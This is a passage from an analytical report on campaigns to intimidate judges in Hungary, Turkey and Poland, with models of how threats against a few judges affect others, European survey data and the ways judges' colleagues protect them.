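Csaba Vasvári was a judge at a district court in Budapest and the spokesman of the National Judicial Council. On 14 August 2022 the Guardian quoted him as saying that he and his colleagues had for several years seen attempts to influence them. He also complained that judicial appointments lacked transparency. The same article reported that the wife of András Zs. Varga, the president of the Kúria, had obtained a senior judicial post although her fellow judges had given another candidate much more support. Vasvári did not comment on that appointment.

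The next day the pro-government daily Magyar Nemzet published an unsigned article about Vasvári's Wikipedia page. Somebody had removed a passage about cases he handled after the Budapest riots of autumn 2006, under Ferenc Gyurcsány's left-wing government. In one of them Vasvári had sentenced a 23-year-old student, Dániel Dukán, to two and a half years in prison for violence against an official. Prosecutors had asked for a one-year suspended sentence, and Dukán said that the police had beaten him. Magyar Nemzet reprinted the deleted passage but conceded that it contained an error.

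The news site Origo repeated the story that day and called Vasvári a judge of the "Gyurcsány terror" in its headline. Two days later Magyar Nemzet announced that information about 2006 had returned to Wikipedia after its report. On 19 August one of its columnists called Vasvári a "shameless blood judge". On 20 August Zsolt Bayer, a commentator and founding member of Fidesz, called him a bastard and wrote that he should be swept off the bench. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Smear Campaign Against a Hungarian Judge* reproduces these texts in translation.

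The 2006 cases were a fair subject for journalists. Dukán's sentence was much harsher than prosecutors had wanted, and a later law annulled his conviction. But the articles appeared 16 years after the riots and one day after the interview, and most of them did not address Vasvári's complaint about appointments. The columnist did try to answer it, arguing that an unfinished corruption case could not prove political interference in the courts.

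### October 2022: from a blog post to a criminal complaint in one day

The second campaign came while the National Judicial Council was in open conflict with György Barna Senyei, the head of the office that runs Hungary's courts. The head of the bailiffs' chamber, a businessman later charged with bribery, had asked a Budapest court president to fire a judge. Senyei ordered an inquiry into the court's handling of complaints and then classified the result. On 5 October 2022 the council formally warned him that refusing to show the result to council members was unlawful.

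Later that month Vasvári and Tamás Matusik, the council's member for international relations, accepted an invitation from the US ambassador, David Pressman, to discuss the state of the courts. Pressman posted about the meeting on Twitter. On 28 October the anonymous blog Tűzfalcsoport asked whether he had "called in" two Hungarian judges. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Smear Campaign Against the Members of the National Judicial Council* and Amnesty International Hungary and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2023) describe the main steps that followed.

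| Date in 2022 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Tűzfalcsoport | Quoted an unnamed source who saw "gross interference" in Hungarian justice |
| 28 October | István Tényi | Asked prosecutors to investigate an unknown person for abuse of authority, on the basis of the blog post |
| 30 October | Miklós Szánthó, head of the Center for Fundamental Rights, a pro-government think tank | Said the judges should consider resigning, or at least apologising |
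| 31 October | Varga | Published a letter on the Kúria's website accusing the council of covering up its members' behaviour |
| 1 and 3 November | Imre Vejkey, chair of parliament's justice committee | Called the meeting interference, then said he would object to either judge hearing a case of his |
| 4 November | Senyei | Called the lawfulness of the meeting "clearly disputable" |
| 9 November | Gergely Gulyás, the minister heading the prime minister's office | Said the visit showed the judges' attitude to independence |

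Each step gave the next writer something to cite. The news site Pesti Srácok reported Tényi's complaint on the day he filed it, under a headline about a possible investigation for abuse of office. Readers could easily have concluded that prosecutors had found something, but Tényi had only written to them about a blog post. After Varga published his letter, commentators could cite him instead of the blog's unnamed source. Zoltán Lomnici Jr., a legal expert at the think tank Századvég, summarised Varga's view for the site 888.hu and said that nothing needed to be added to the opinion of the country's top judge.

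Vejkey's comment affected the judges' work more directly. He said he would doubt their impartiality, especially in a case about Christian values, because they had consulted an ambassador whose values were different. Anyone on the government's side who lost a case before Vasvári or Matusik could now cite a senior member of parliament's doubts as a reason to distrust the ruling.

The campaign also drew on events from 2006. Origo headlined a later article "Biden's man met with Gyurcsány's blood judge". Several writers mocked the ambassador's marriage to a man, which had no bearing on whether two judges should have met him.

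### How the campaigners' critics reached 450 publications

The figure of "more than 450 publications" comes from a numbered list of 459 items dated 28 October to 31 December 2022, which Amnesty International Hungary and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee attached to their submission. The list counts every appearance of a text separately, including broadcasts, printed articles, web versions and reprints. It has eight items for the first day, seven for the second and 21 for the third.

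Bayer's column "Clown diplomacy" appears on the list at least four times because it ran in Magyar Nemzet's printed paper, on its website and on two other sites. County news sites account for much of the rest. On 9 December, 19 of them carried the same headline about Pressman meeting Katalin Cseh, an opposition member of the European Parliament. A week earlier, about 20 had carried a headline about American money for the Hungarian left. Neither headline mentions the judges. Some such articles referred to the embassy meeting only in passing, as another example of American influence.

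The list is therefore evidence of how often readers could come across the story, not of 450 separate attacks on Vasvári and Matusik, and far fewer than 450 people wrote the articles. Most of the county sites belong to one publisher, Mediaworks, which also owns Magyar Nemzet, so a central editor could publish a text across the country within hours. Identical headlines on the same day are strong evidence of central distribution. They do not prove that the government ordered the articles, although ministers and court leaders kept supplying new material.

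The groups' selection of translated articles is also broad. It includes ordinary news reports, an opinion poll and a supposed transcript of the meeting, apparently written as satire by the site Kontra.

### The embassy's reply and the case against the judges

The embassy called the meeting normal diplomacy. It called the coverage a coordinated media attack that seemed intended "to instill fear in those who wish to engage" with American representatives, according to Telex's *The US Embassy in Budapest speaks out against state media's attack*. The National Judicial Council pointed out that Tünde Handó, a former head of the courts' office who was close to the government, had also met the American ambassador. The council discussed the visit on 2 November and reported no suggestion that the two had lost their independence or broken ethical rules. Varga maintained his objections. He had also tried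 to discredit the council's first statement by saying its metadata showed that Vasvári had edited it.

The critics had serious arguments. Hungarian law bars judges from political activity, their ethical code tells them to avoid even the appearance of bias, and an ambassador acts on a government's instructions. Nobody outside the room knew what the three had discussed, and Varga said that the council had neither authorised the meeting nor put it on its agenda. He argued that a judge who enters politics loses the protection of judicial independence. Senyei argued more narrowly that judges who speak for the council become public figures and must tolerate more criticism. His office conceded that the law did not clearly separate what a judge may do in public from what a judge may do as a council member.

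Varga and others also claimed that the meeting broke the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which requires embassies to conduct official business through the host country's foreign ministry or another agreed ministry. This rule binds the embassy, so any breach would have been Ambassador Pressman's. Varga himself received Pressman at the Kúria in mid-November. He had said that courtesy visits to a court leader's office were normal, but that the earlier meeting was different because it took place at the embassy and involved criticism of Hungary.

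The council's role weakens the argument about politics. Hungary's constitution makes it responsible for supervising how the courts are run, so its representatives have to be able to discuss that subject, including with foreigners. Matusik cited an opinion by the Council of Europe's advisory body of judges, which holds that a judge who speaks for a judicial council deserves more protection. The critics could reasonably have asked for an agenda and a public note of the meeting, but demands for resignation and prosecution were out of proportion to their concerns.

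### Hungary from 2025 to the 2026 election

In early 2025, when Hungarian judges were planning a demonstration for their independence, Bayer proposed listing the participants. Pro-Fidesz politicians, public figures and journalists could then object whenever a judge on the list received one of their cases. This would have turned Vejkey's 2022 remark into a standing procedure. Gulyás found it hard to reconcile demonstrating with a judge's role. He added that reporting on a demonstration was lawful, so participants had to expect it. The council called such a list unlawful.

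The television channel TV2 falsely reported that no judges had attended the demonstration on 22 February, and the Hungarian Association of Judges sued. Amnesty International Hungary's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2026) reports that the association had a final judgment in its favour by early August. The association won because TV2 had made a factual claim that a court could check. Such a lawsuit offers much less help against a phrase like "blood judge", which is an opinion.

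Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, went further in a speech on the national holiday of 15 March 2025. He promised a spring cleaning and said "The bugs have survived winter". He said his government was dismantling a financial machine that had used "corrupt dollars" to buy politicians, judges, journalists, civil society groups and activists. He could say that he meant only people who had taken foreign money, but he named no judge and offered no evidence that any judge had taken it, so listeners could apply the description to any judge who had criticised the government. Varga responded that political statements inevitably provoke political responses. Orbán again spoke of bought judges in February 2026.

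Pro-government articles targeted Matusik again in April 2025, after he refused to order pre-trial detention for a suspect in a large drug case. They suggested that his supposed hostility to the government might explain the decision. A higher court had upheld it, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2026).

In November 2025 someone leaked the personal data of about 200,000 people from a mobile app linked to Tisza, then an opposition party. Pro-government media searched the data for judges, published their names and noted that the leak included addresses and phone numbers. Hungary's data protection authority warned that spreading such data was unlawful. Judges may not join parties, but they may vote, and Matusik argued that downloading an app to read about a party's events was not forbidden. The judges who spoke publicly said they had never registered.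 Varga nevertheless announced that he was ready to "conduct the appropriate procedures" if he received credible evidence against a judge. The National Judicial Council replied that only the service courts could discipline judges.

The leaked list was soon used against a judge in a pending case. In December a Budapest judge temporarily banned distribution of a special issue of Bors, a pro-government tabloid, about Tisza's alleged tax plans. János Lázár, the construction and transport minister, called her a "TISZA judge". Máté Kocsis, leader of the Fidesz group in parliament, claimed that her name and address matched an entry in the leaked data. In January 2026 a private individual reported her to the police for abuse of office.

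The judge denied having downloaded the app or given the party her data, and an inquiry by her court's president confirmed this. In February the court president filed a criminal complaint against unknown persons for misusing judges' data. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee objected that such inquiries still put the judges under suspicion when court leaders could have defended them from the start. The objection has some merit, but the inquiry also gave her a finding of fact, which a statement of support could not have done. The inquiry took about two months, and by then Lázár had told a public meeting that court leaders should get rid of politically biased judges.

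The politicians who had joined in these attacks lost power along with Orbán's party in April 2026, but the names and addresses remained in the leaked files.

### Turkey: nine photographs and a criminal complaint

Turkish voters elected Can Atalay, a lawyer, to parliament in May 2023 while he was in prison. A court had sentenced him to 18 years over the Gezi Park protests of 2013. On 25 October 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled by nine votes to five that keeping him in prison violated his right to liberty and his right to hold the seat he had won.

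On 8 November a chamber of the Court of Cassation refused to follow the ruling and filed a criminal complaint against the nine judges in the majority, accusing them of breaching the constitution and exceeding their powers. Pro-government media printed the judges' names and photographs. President Erdoğan then said the Constitutional Court had made one mistake after another, but also described himself as an arbiter between the courts.

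The courts disagreed about whether Atalay had parliamentary immunity. The Turkish constitution denies immunity to members who were under investigation for certain crimes against the state before their election. The Court of Cassation held that this exception covered Atalay, and that the Constitutional Court had acted as an appeal court over a criminal conviction. The nine judges considered the exception too vague for courts to apply without a clear law. The constitution also makes the Constitutional Court's rulings binding on every other court, so the Court of Cassation had no evident right to refuse to follow the ruling, let alone to seek the nine judges' prosecution.

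The complaint is not known to have led to charges. Prosecutors needed the Constitutional Court's own permission to investigate its members. They had avoided asking for it in Alparslan Altan's case in 2016 by claiming that he was caught in the act of a crime, but that claim would not have been plausible against judges who had only signed a public ruling. The court's majority did not reverse itself under the pressure, and the court ruled for Atalay again in December 2023. The Court of Cassation again refused to comply, Atalay remained in prison, and parliament stripped him of his seat in January 2024.

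Turkish prosecutors can treat public criticism of legal officials very differently from one case to another. In January 2025 Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition mayor of Istanbul, attacked the city's chief prosecutor in a speech. Prosecutors charged him, partly under an anti-terrorism provision that forbids making targets of officials, and in July a court sentenced him to a year and eight months for insult and threat. No comparable case is known against those who published the nine judges' photographs, although judges and prosecutors have the same right to personal safety.

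### Poland: a campaign from inside the justice ministry

The Hungarian and Turkish campaigns happened in public. In Poland, the people behind one campaign tried to stay hidden, but on 19 August 2019 the news site Onet published private messages between Łukasz Piebiak, a deputy justice minister, and an online activist called Emilia. She was married at the time to Tomasz Szmydt, a judge who worked for the new National Council of the Judiciary.

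According to Onet, Emilia spread damaging material about judges who opposed the government's changes to the courts, and Piebiak encouraged and helped her. The best-known target was Krystian Markiewicz, the head of Iustitia. Emilia prepared an anonymous letter with rumours about his private life and sent it to Iustitia's branches and his home. Onet reported that Piebiak had given her the address. When she worried about going to prison, Piebiak told her that nobody was locked up for doing good.

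The ministry supervised the courts, and judges seconded to it knew their colleagues' careers, disputes and gossip. This meant private information could be obtained without hacking. Someone could take it from an official file or a conversation between judges and share it on a messaging app, and from there it could be passed to an activist with no visible connection to the government. Journalists later described a chat group called "Kasta" ("caste", the government's insult for the judiciary), in which judges close to the ministry discussed their opponents. Several of the people named as members denied taking part.

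Piebiak resigned the day after Onet's first article. He denied the accusations and said he was leaving for the sake of the reforms. Ziobro, the justice minister, said he had known nothing, and nobody has proved otherwise. He presented the affair as judges fighting other judges. That was partly true, since many of those involved were judges, but Piebiak was also a senior member of the government.

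The same judges also faced formal proceedings. In December 2019 a deputy disciplinary officer charged Markiewicz over letters he had sent to judges of the disciplinary courts. The charges were public and concerned his professional conduct, and there is no proof that they were part of the same plan as the anonymous letter.

The criminal investigation made little progress while Ziobro headed the prosecution service. After the change of government in December 2023, prosecutors revived it and sought to lift the immunity of judges they suspected, including Piebiak. These judges have the same immunity as the people they allegedly smeared. Disciplinary cases over the affair followed in 2026, but no criminal conviction is known. The evidence is also problematic because much of it came from insiders. One of them, Szmydt, fled to Belarus in May 2024, and Polish prosecutors accused him of spying.

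### Four elements the campaigns shared

All three campaigns depended on personal data, some of which was already public. The Polish activist needed an address from an official, and the Hungarian list of 2025 came from a theft. But in Turkey the ruling showed how each judge had voted, and in 2022 the American ambassador had publicised the embassy meeting himself. The harm came from combining facts, such as a judge's vote with their face, or an unpopular decision with a home address. Keeping judges' names secret would prevent some of this, but people before a court need to know who is judging them.

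Repetition made weak claims look established, most clearly in Hungary, where one company could publish a text on some 20 local sites in a day. In Turkey, business groups close to the government own much of the national press. The Polish campaign relied more on letters and anonymous accounts, and central control over media is least certain there.

Rumours then became news when officials endorsed them, as Varga, Gulyás and Kocsis did in Hungary and Erdoğan and the Court of Cassation did in Turkey. Piebiak did not endorse the Polish material openly, and he lost his post within a day of his part becoming public. Hungarian officials who attacked judges under their own names did not lose their posts at the time. The secrecy of the Polish campaign therefore made it harder to trace, but also caused a scandal when the campaign was discovered.

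In most cases a formal complaint came last, but in October 2022 it came on the first day. Filing one takes almost no effort, and journalists can then truthfully report that someone has accused a judge of a crime, even if the accusation is baseless. The Hungarian and Turkish complaints are not known to have led to charges against any of the judges. But a complaint gives the press a new headline, and the judge cannot easily respond, because judges are supposed to say little in public about their own cases.

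## How pressure on a few changes the conduct of many

Polish disciplinary officers formally charged a very small share of the country's judges, so the charges could have directly changed very few rulings. Any wider effect depended on what other judges concluded from seeing their colleagues charged.

### One official's choice

Imagine an official who is deciding whether to give in to a threat. Yielding is tempting when:

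chance of punishment × loss > cost of yielding

The chance is the official's own estimate of how much more likely punishment becomes if they refuse. The loss is everything the punishment would take away. Juszczyszyn's punishment, for example, took away his cases and 40% of his pay. Yielding also means giving something up, such as self-respect, the respect of colleagues, or safety from investigation by a later government.

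In an invented example, a judge values the loss from a suspension at €60,000, counting both pay and distress, and would give up €15,000 to avoid signing a ruling she believes is wrong. Signing becomes tempting when she thinks the chance of suspension is above 25%, because her expected loss from refusing then exceeds €15,000. At 10%, the expected loss is €6,000, so she refuses, while at 30% it is €18,000.

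Few people would make this calculation, and some judges would refuse to sign a wrongful ruling whatever the consequences. But the calculation helps distinguish the ways a government can apply pressure. It can make punishment seem more likely, or make it worse by involving the judge's family. It can also make yielding easier by supplying a respectable legal argument for the ruling it wants.

### Why threats make bribes cheaper

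A government or pressure group can combine threats with rewards. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this combination. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials. The model covers private pressure groups and treats lawsuits and smear campaigns as punishments alongside violence. It also fits a government reasonably well, although a government would be more likely to offer a promotion than cash.

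The model has two stages. People first choose between a public post with a fixed wage, *w*, and a private job that pays according to their ability. The recruiter gives the post to the ablest applicant. A pressure group then asks the new official for a favour, offering a bribe, *b*, and threatening a punishment, *p*, for refusing. An official who does the favour loses *c*, through guilt or the risk of getting caught. The official is sure that the group will carry out its threat. If the punishment were uncertain, *p* would be the chance of punishment times the loss it would cause.

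An official who accepts ends up with *w + b − c*, and one who refuses ends up with *w − p*. The official therefore accepts if the bribe is at least *c − p*. Without a threat, the bribe would have to be at least *c*. In the example above, a threat worth €6,000 was not enough to move the judge, but it would reduce the bribe she required from €15,000 to €9,000.

Threats also use few resources because the group has to carry them out only when an official refuses. In the model some officials always refuse, perhaps because they are incorruptible or because someone is watching them. When more officials are able to accept, the group has to punish less often. Groups with less to gain then find it worthwhile to apply pressure, so corruption becomes more common.

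The prediction about who takes office follows from the same sums. An official who accepts the cheaper bribe gets *w + (c − p) − c*, which is *w − p*, the same as an official who refuses. The threat therefore leaves every official worse off by *p*. If the wage is €50,000 and the threat is equivalent to losing €6,000, the post is worth €44,000, and people who can earn more elsewhere will not apply. The model predicts less able officials but not less honest ones, because the threat hurts honest and corruptible officials equally.

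This result assumes that private earnings measure ability and that money is the main motive. Someone who wants to be a judge out of a sense of duty may apply anyway. Still, Dal Bó and colleagues give a real example that fits the result. During Argentina's banking crisis in 2002, banks could easily sue the officials who regulated them, and the central bank had two empty seats on its board. Its president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity, partly because he was struggling to attract good candidates. Congress refused, and he resigned.

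Higher pay is a possible remedy, but it can also lead to more violence against officeholders. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, and that criminal groups then used more violence against them. The difference came from how politicians behaved in office, not from better candidates coming forward.

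The model also applies to immunity, which protects honest officials from false accusations and corrupt officials from true ones. When courts are bad at telling true accusations from false ones, immunity mainly helps the honest and makes officials harder to bribe, but when courts are good at it, immunity mainly helps the corrupt. This gives some support to both the Polish Constitutional Tribunal's defence of procedural immunity and the Venice Commission's doubts about it, though for different countries.

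### From the target to the onlookers

The officials in the model believe every threat. In practice people need a reason to believe one, and a colleague's punishment provides it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 judges would each lose €60,000 if punished, and that their costs of yielding are spread evenly between zero and €60,000. If they all put the chance of punishment at 10%, the ten judges whose cost is below €6,000 are tempted to yield. The government then suspends one judge, and the others raise their estimate to 30%. About 30 of them are now tempted to yield, roughly 20 more than before the suspension.

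How far the estimate rises depends on whether the onlookers think the same thing could happen to them. They may reassure themselves that the suspended judge was reckless or did something they would never do, but a vague offence makes this harder. If the law forbids one specific act and only ten of the 100 judges have cases in which it might arise, the suspension tempts about two more judges instead of 20. If the law punishes conduct that compromises the dignity of the office, as Poland's did, all 100 may remember something they did that could count.

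Dal Bó and colleagues describe an extreme case from Colombia. In June 2002 the FARC, a guerrilla group, demanded that 463 mayors resign and threatened them with kidnapping and murder. Two months later two mayors were dead and 222, almost half, had resigned. The FARC had threatened all of the mayors, so they were not simply onlookers, but the killings showed that the threat was serious.

Milder punishments can also warn colleagues. The Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Turkish Appeals Court Judges Lose Their Seats Over Decision Angering Government Agency* (2025) describes how four judges of a Turkish appeal chamber were abruptly moved to other posts after the chamber overturned convictions in a politically sensitive case. Nine judges from other courts joined the chamber. The group, which campaigns for persecuted lawyers, calls this retaliation. Whatever the motive, other appeal judges could see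 that the transfers came soon after the ruling.

### The chilling effect in *Baka v. Hungary*

Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" for the effect of a punishment on people who were not themselves punished. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016) shows how this effect can matter in a case about one person.

András Baka had spent 17 years as a judge at the Strasbourg court before Hungary's parliament elected him president of the Supreme Court in 2009, for a six-year term. He also led the council that ran the judiciary at the time, and the law required him to give an opinion on bills affecting the courts. Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and began extensive reforms. Baka criticised a bill to annul convictions from the 2006 riots. He also objected to lowering judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which would end the careers of 274 judges in 2012, about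 a tenth of the total.

In August 2011 he challenged a law before the Constitutional Court, using a power no Supreme Court president had used before. On 3 November he told parliament that the planned new head of court administration would have "unconstitutional" powers. In December the Constitutional Court struck down the provisions he had challenged in August.

Fidesz politicians said in April and October 2011 that the Supreme Court would get a new name, the Kúria, but keep Baka as its president. Between 19 and 23 November, members of the majority proposed ending his term. He lost the post on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early. Parliament also required the Kúria's president to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary. Baka's years as a judge in Strasbourg did not count, so he could not be a candidate. He stayed at the Kúria as head of a civil division.

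The government argued that Baka's old post no longer existed, because the reform separated the leadership of the top court from the management of all the courts. It said his job had been closer to a political appointment than to ordinary judging. It also argued that his criticism could not have been the reason for removing him, because politicians had promised to keep him when he had already criticised some of the reforms.

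The proposals to remove Baka came less than three weeks after his November speech and contradicted the government's earlier statements. The Strasbourg judges held that this sequence required the government to prove it had another reason for removing him, and that it had failed to do so. The top court's role had not changed enough to require a new president, and nobody had questioned Baka's competence.

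The court considered the effect on other judges when it assessed whether the removal was proportionate. A penalty for speech does more harm if it also silences people who were not penalised, because the public loses their contribution to the debate. The court wrote that Baka's removal "must have discouraged not only him but also other judges" from speaking publicly about judicial reforms. It found violations of his freedom of expression and his right to a court, and awarded him €70,000.

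The words "must have" show that the court was making an inference. It did not need testimony from judges who had kept quiet, and it did not estimate how many there were. The inference is reasonable, since people afraid to speak are unlikely to say so. But it is about public debate and does not establish that any judge decided a case differently.

According to Amnesty International Hungary, the Budapest regional court cited the Baka judgment in 2025 when it ruled in favour of the adviser whom the Kúria's president had dismissed. In April 2026 Amnesty told the Council of Europe that Hungary had still not introduced the general safeguards the judgment required. Hallam (2026), in *Hungary's parliament elects Orban critic as new president*, reported that parliament elected Baka president of Hungary on 11 August 2026 by 140 votes to six, after Magyar's majority had amended the constitution to end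 the previous president's term early.

### What judges report in surveys

Anonymous surveys can reach judges who would not speak publicly. In early 2025, the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ 2025) ran an anonymous online survey, and 19,136 judges from 30 countries replied. On average across the participating court systems, 5% said that in the past three years they had been affected by actual or threatened disciplinary or other official action because of how they had decided a case, compared with 4% in 2022. The figure was 12% in Moldova and 39% in Ukraine. These answers do not show whether the action was justified or whether the judges then ruled differently.

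About 1,000 Hungarian judges took part. On average, they rated the independence of their country's judges 7.0 out of 10, one of the lowest scores. Their trust in the institutions that should protect them had fallen sharply since 2022.

| Statement | Hungarian judges who agreed, 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The supreme court has respected my independence | 76% | 45% |
| The judicial council has respected my independence | 72% | 59% |
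| The judicial council has suitable means to defend judges' independence | 35% | 25% |
| New judges get their first post solely on ability and experience | 40% | 23% |

The fall in the Kúria's figure is consistent with judges having noticed how its president treated András Kovács, whom he suspended as head of panel a few months before the survey. The fall does not prove that they did, because the question also covers everything else the Kúria did in three years. A larger share of the Hungarian respondents, 73%, said that changes to pay, pensions or retirement age had affected their independence, and these changes were not aimed at individual critics.

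Direct orders seem to be rare. In Hungary, no more than 5% of respondents said that their court's management had pressed them to decide a case in a particular way. The survey cannot show whether this is because most judges still decide freely or because some anticipate what their superiors want and don't need to be pressed.

Judges may also be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that fear affects them. Judges across Europe rated their own independence at 9.0 on average, but that of judges in their country at 8.4. ENCJ suggests that self-serving bias explains part of this gap.

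The survey also goes only to serving judges. Hungary first took part in 2019, years after the lower retirement age had begun to push older judges out. Those who remain may report less pressure if the most outspoken judges have left, because they give the authorities less reason to apply it. The results may also make the judiciary look braver than it was if the most frightened judges have left.

Turkey did not take part. Neither did Poland, because its National Council of the Judiciary does not currently belong to the network. These results therefore cannot show how Polish judges reacted to the Disciplinary Chamber or how Turkish judges reacted to the arrests of 2016.

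### Rulings before and after a purge

Rulings are better evidence of conduct than opinions are, but they are hard to compare fairly. Sener, in a thesis at Sabancı University in Istanbul, studied how members of Turkey's Constitutional Court voted on requests to annul laws. They were significantly less likely to find laws unconstitutional between 2010 and 2016 than between 2002 and 2010.

The comparison shows that the court as a whole became less likely to overturn laws. This could reflect growing caution, but it does not establish that fear changed any particular judge's vote. Constitutional amendments in 2010 had changed the court's membership, and the new members may have been more willing to let laws stand. The laws under challenge also changed, and some of the later ones may have been easier to defend.

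The purge that followed the 2016 coup attempt makes such comparisons even harder. RealClearWorld's *Erdogan's Judges Are Making a Mockery of Justice* (2020), an opinion article, cites a Reuters calculation that at least 45% of Turkey's roughly 21,000 judges and prosecutors had three years' experience or less. Freedom House, an American group that monitors democracy, reported that lawyers were arguing cases before judges fresh out of law school. A comparison of rulings from 2015 and 2019 would therefore involve many different judges. The newcomers' inexperience might also affect their decisions, whether or not they were afraid.

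Judges sometimes changed during a single trial. Reuters' *How Turkey's courts turned on Erdogan's foes* (2020) describes the trial of two Kurdish politicians, Gültan Kışanak and Sebahat Tuncel, before a three-judge panel. Sixteen judges sat on the panel over only about a dozen sessions before it convicted both women in 2019. Officials said such changes were routine. With so much turnover, a researcher could hardly attribute the verdict to pressure on any one judge.

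Garoupa and Spruk (2024), in *Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence*, compared Turkey with other countries between 1987 and 2023, using experts' ratings of judicial independence instead of rulings. One rating measures purges, from zero for a massive and arbitrary purge to four for no removals. Such ratings are useful for tracking a country's institutions over time. They are much less useful for finding out whether a purge changed how the remaining judges behaved, because experts who know about the purge may lower their other ratings too.

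Evidence from Pakistan suggests that the choice of judges can matter a great deal even without intimidation. Mehmood (2021), in *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges*, studied a reform that ended the president's discretion over judicial appointments. Judges had to retire at a fixed age, so courts with older judges began appointing judges under the new rules sooner. This let Mehmood separate the reform's effect from that of other changes. He estimated that presidential appointment led the government to expropriate additional land worth 0.14% of GDP every year. Selection could therefore also explain much of the change in Turkey.

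A convincing test of whether fear changes rulings would follow the same judges through similar cases before and after a close colleague was punished, and compare them with judges elsewhere who had less reason to feel threatened. None of these studies does this. It is plausible that punishing a few judges changes the rulings of many others, but the effect remains largely unmeasured.

### Judges who became more defiant

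Punishment can also fail to deter, or provoke resistance. After Juszczyszyn's suspension, other Polish judges kept questioning colleagues' appointments, and most of the 21 cases Mazur counted date from 2020. In Turkey, the Constitutional Court ruled for Can Atalay again despite the criminal complaint against nine of its members.

Kovács also continued his legal action in Hungary, and on 18 November 2025 the Kúria's president dropped his challenge to the judgment in Kovács's favour. Amnesty International Hungary reports that the Kúria then complained of being put under undue pressure. The National Judicial Council publicly replied that this statement undermined confidence in the courts.

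The calculation described at the start can explain this kind of defiance. A judge who has already lost pay and cases has less left to lose. Giving in may also become harder once a dispute is public, because colleagues would see it as surrender. Support from colleagues can make it harder still, especially when judges organise.

But it is hard to tell whether pressure made these judges bolder or they had been bold all along. Defiant judges are also much easier to count than cautious ones. The 21 judges were about one in 500 Polish judges, and nobody knows how many others avoided the question of appointments because of what had happened to Juszczyszyn.

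Some judges may defy a government because they expect it to lose power. Good Authority's *A Turkish court sentenced Erdogan's rival to prison. That could backfire* cites the law professor Bertil Emrah Oder's finding that judges on Turkey's higher courts were "not fully obedient". It also cites the political scientist Gretchen Helmke's finding that judges under political pressure often rule against a government that is likely to lose the next election. Such a government may not be in power long enough to punish them, and its successor may hold their obedience against them. The article suggested that Turkish judges might become more willing to rule for the opposition if Erdoğan's popularity kept falling before the 2023 election, which he won.

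## Colleagues as protection

Whether a threat against an officeholder works depends partly on the officeholder's colleagues. They can reduce the harm of punishment by replacing a suspended judge's pay and finding the judge a lawyer. They can make punishment less likely by doing the same thing as the target, so that investigators have too many people to pursue. The target also has more reason to resist when respected colleagues would notice them yielding.

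Colleagues also carry out much of the punishment. Judges sit on disciplinary courts, give opinions on transfers and take over the cases of removed colleagues. If they refuse, the government has to find somebody else. If they take over the cases but rule as the removed colleague did, the government gains little from the removal.

Acting together in large numbers can reduce each judge's risk. Polish disciplinary officers had formally charged 34 judges by September 2020, and 3,911 judges signed an appeal against the Disciplinary Chamber in July 2021. If the officers had picked 34 of those signatories at random, each would have had a less than 1% chance of being charged. With the invented loss of €60,000 used earlier, each signatory's expected loss would be roughly €520. But officers don't pick at random, so the leaders of associations and the first people to act remain exposed.

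### Lawyers and money in Poland

Poland's judges had associations long before they needed colleagues to protect them. The largest, Iustitia, has about 3,700 members, more than a third of the country's judges. Themis is smaller. *Judges under stress* (Bojarski, 2025), a guide for judges facing political pressure, describes the support these associations organised. Bojarski took part in some of the planning and openly favours judicial resistance, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

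Polish judges may represent colleagues in disciplinary proceedings, and many did. Practising lawyers also helped, almost always for free. When a support organisation heard of a political attack on a judge, it contacted the judge to offer help. The Justice Defence Committee, one of these organisations, also arranged psychologists and psychiatrists. Juszczyszyn, Tuleya and Żurek each had dozens of cases at once, some brought against them and some by them. Few judges could have paid for that many on a reduced salary.

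In June 2018 the committee discussed a fund for judges who lost pay, but decided nobody needed it yet. The first pay cuts came soon afterwards, and judges set one up. Iustitia supported five judges, some regularly and others occasionally. This is the easiest form of help to trace, because the money directly replaced part of the penalty. It also cost each contributor little. If 3,700 members on equal salaries share one colleague's 40% pay cut, each gives up about 0.01% of a salary.

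### Refusing to take part

Polish court presidents had to ask their court's college, a small committee, for an opinion before moving a judge to another division. Until parliament changed the law, judges elected most of the college's members. In 2018 the vice-president of the Toruń regional court tried four times to transfer Aleksandra Marek-Ossowska, a criminal judge with more than 20 years' experience. The college condemned the attempts, pointing out that courts usually move their most junior judges. The vice-president then put her in an office without a telephone or internet connection, took away her secretary and demanded monthly reports on all 120 of her cases.

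The president of the court in Kraków wanted to transfer Żurek. The court's college asked for data to justify the transfer, and at the next meeting only two of its ten members filled in their ballot papers. The president declared that the college had given its opinion, then transferred him anyway.

Parliament later replaced the elected members of the colleges with court presidents. From November 2018, judges' assemblies in Gdańsk and then elsewhere also refused to give opinions on candidates for judicial posts, because they did not accept the new National Council of the Judiciary. Parliament responded by removing that step from the appointment procedure. The refusals had a real but temporary effect. They forced the government to legislate in public, which it can normally avoid by putting pressure on individuals.

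Refusing to fill vacant places was a harder tactic to use. The associations asked judges not to stand for the new council, and almost everyone complied, but the 18 judges who stood in 2018 and the 19 who stood in 2022 were enough to fill its 15 judicial seats. To leave even one seat empty, the boycott would have needed no more than 14 of about 10,000 judges to stand. A boycott is more likely to work when a government needs many people, or people with a rare skill.

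Judges could also use their rulings to help a colleague. Juszczyszyn's lawyer, Michał Romanowski, intended the applications to all 46 regional courts partly to test how frightened judges were. The judges in Olsztyn and Bydgoszcz who ruled for Juszczyszyn took a personal risk, but his court's president refused to carry out their orders.

Tuleya's colleagues had more success in November 2022, when three Supreme Court judges ended his suspension. The judges sat in the chamber that had formal power over suspensions, and the president of Tuleya's court accepted their decision.

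### Letters and marches

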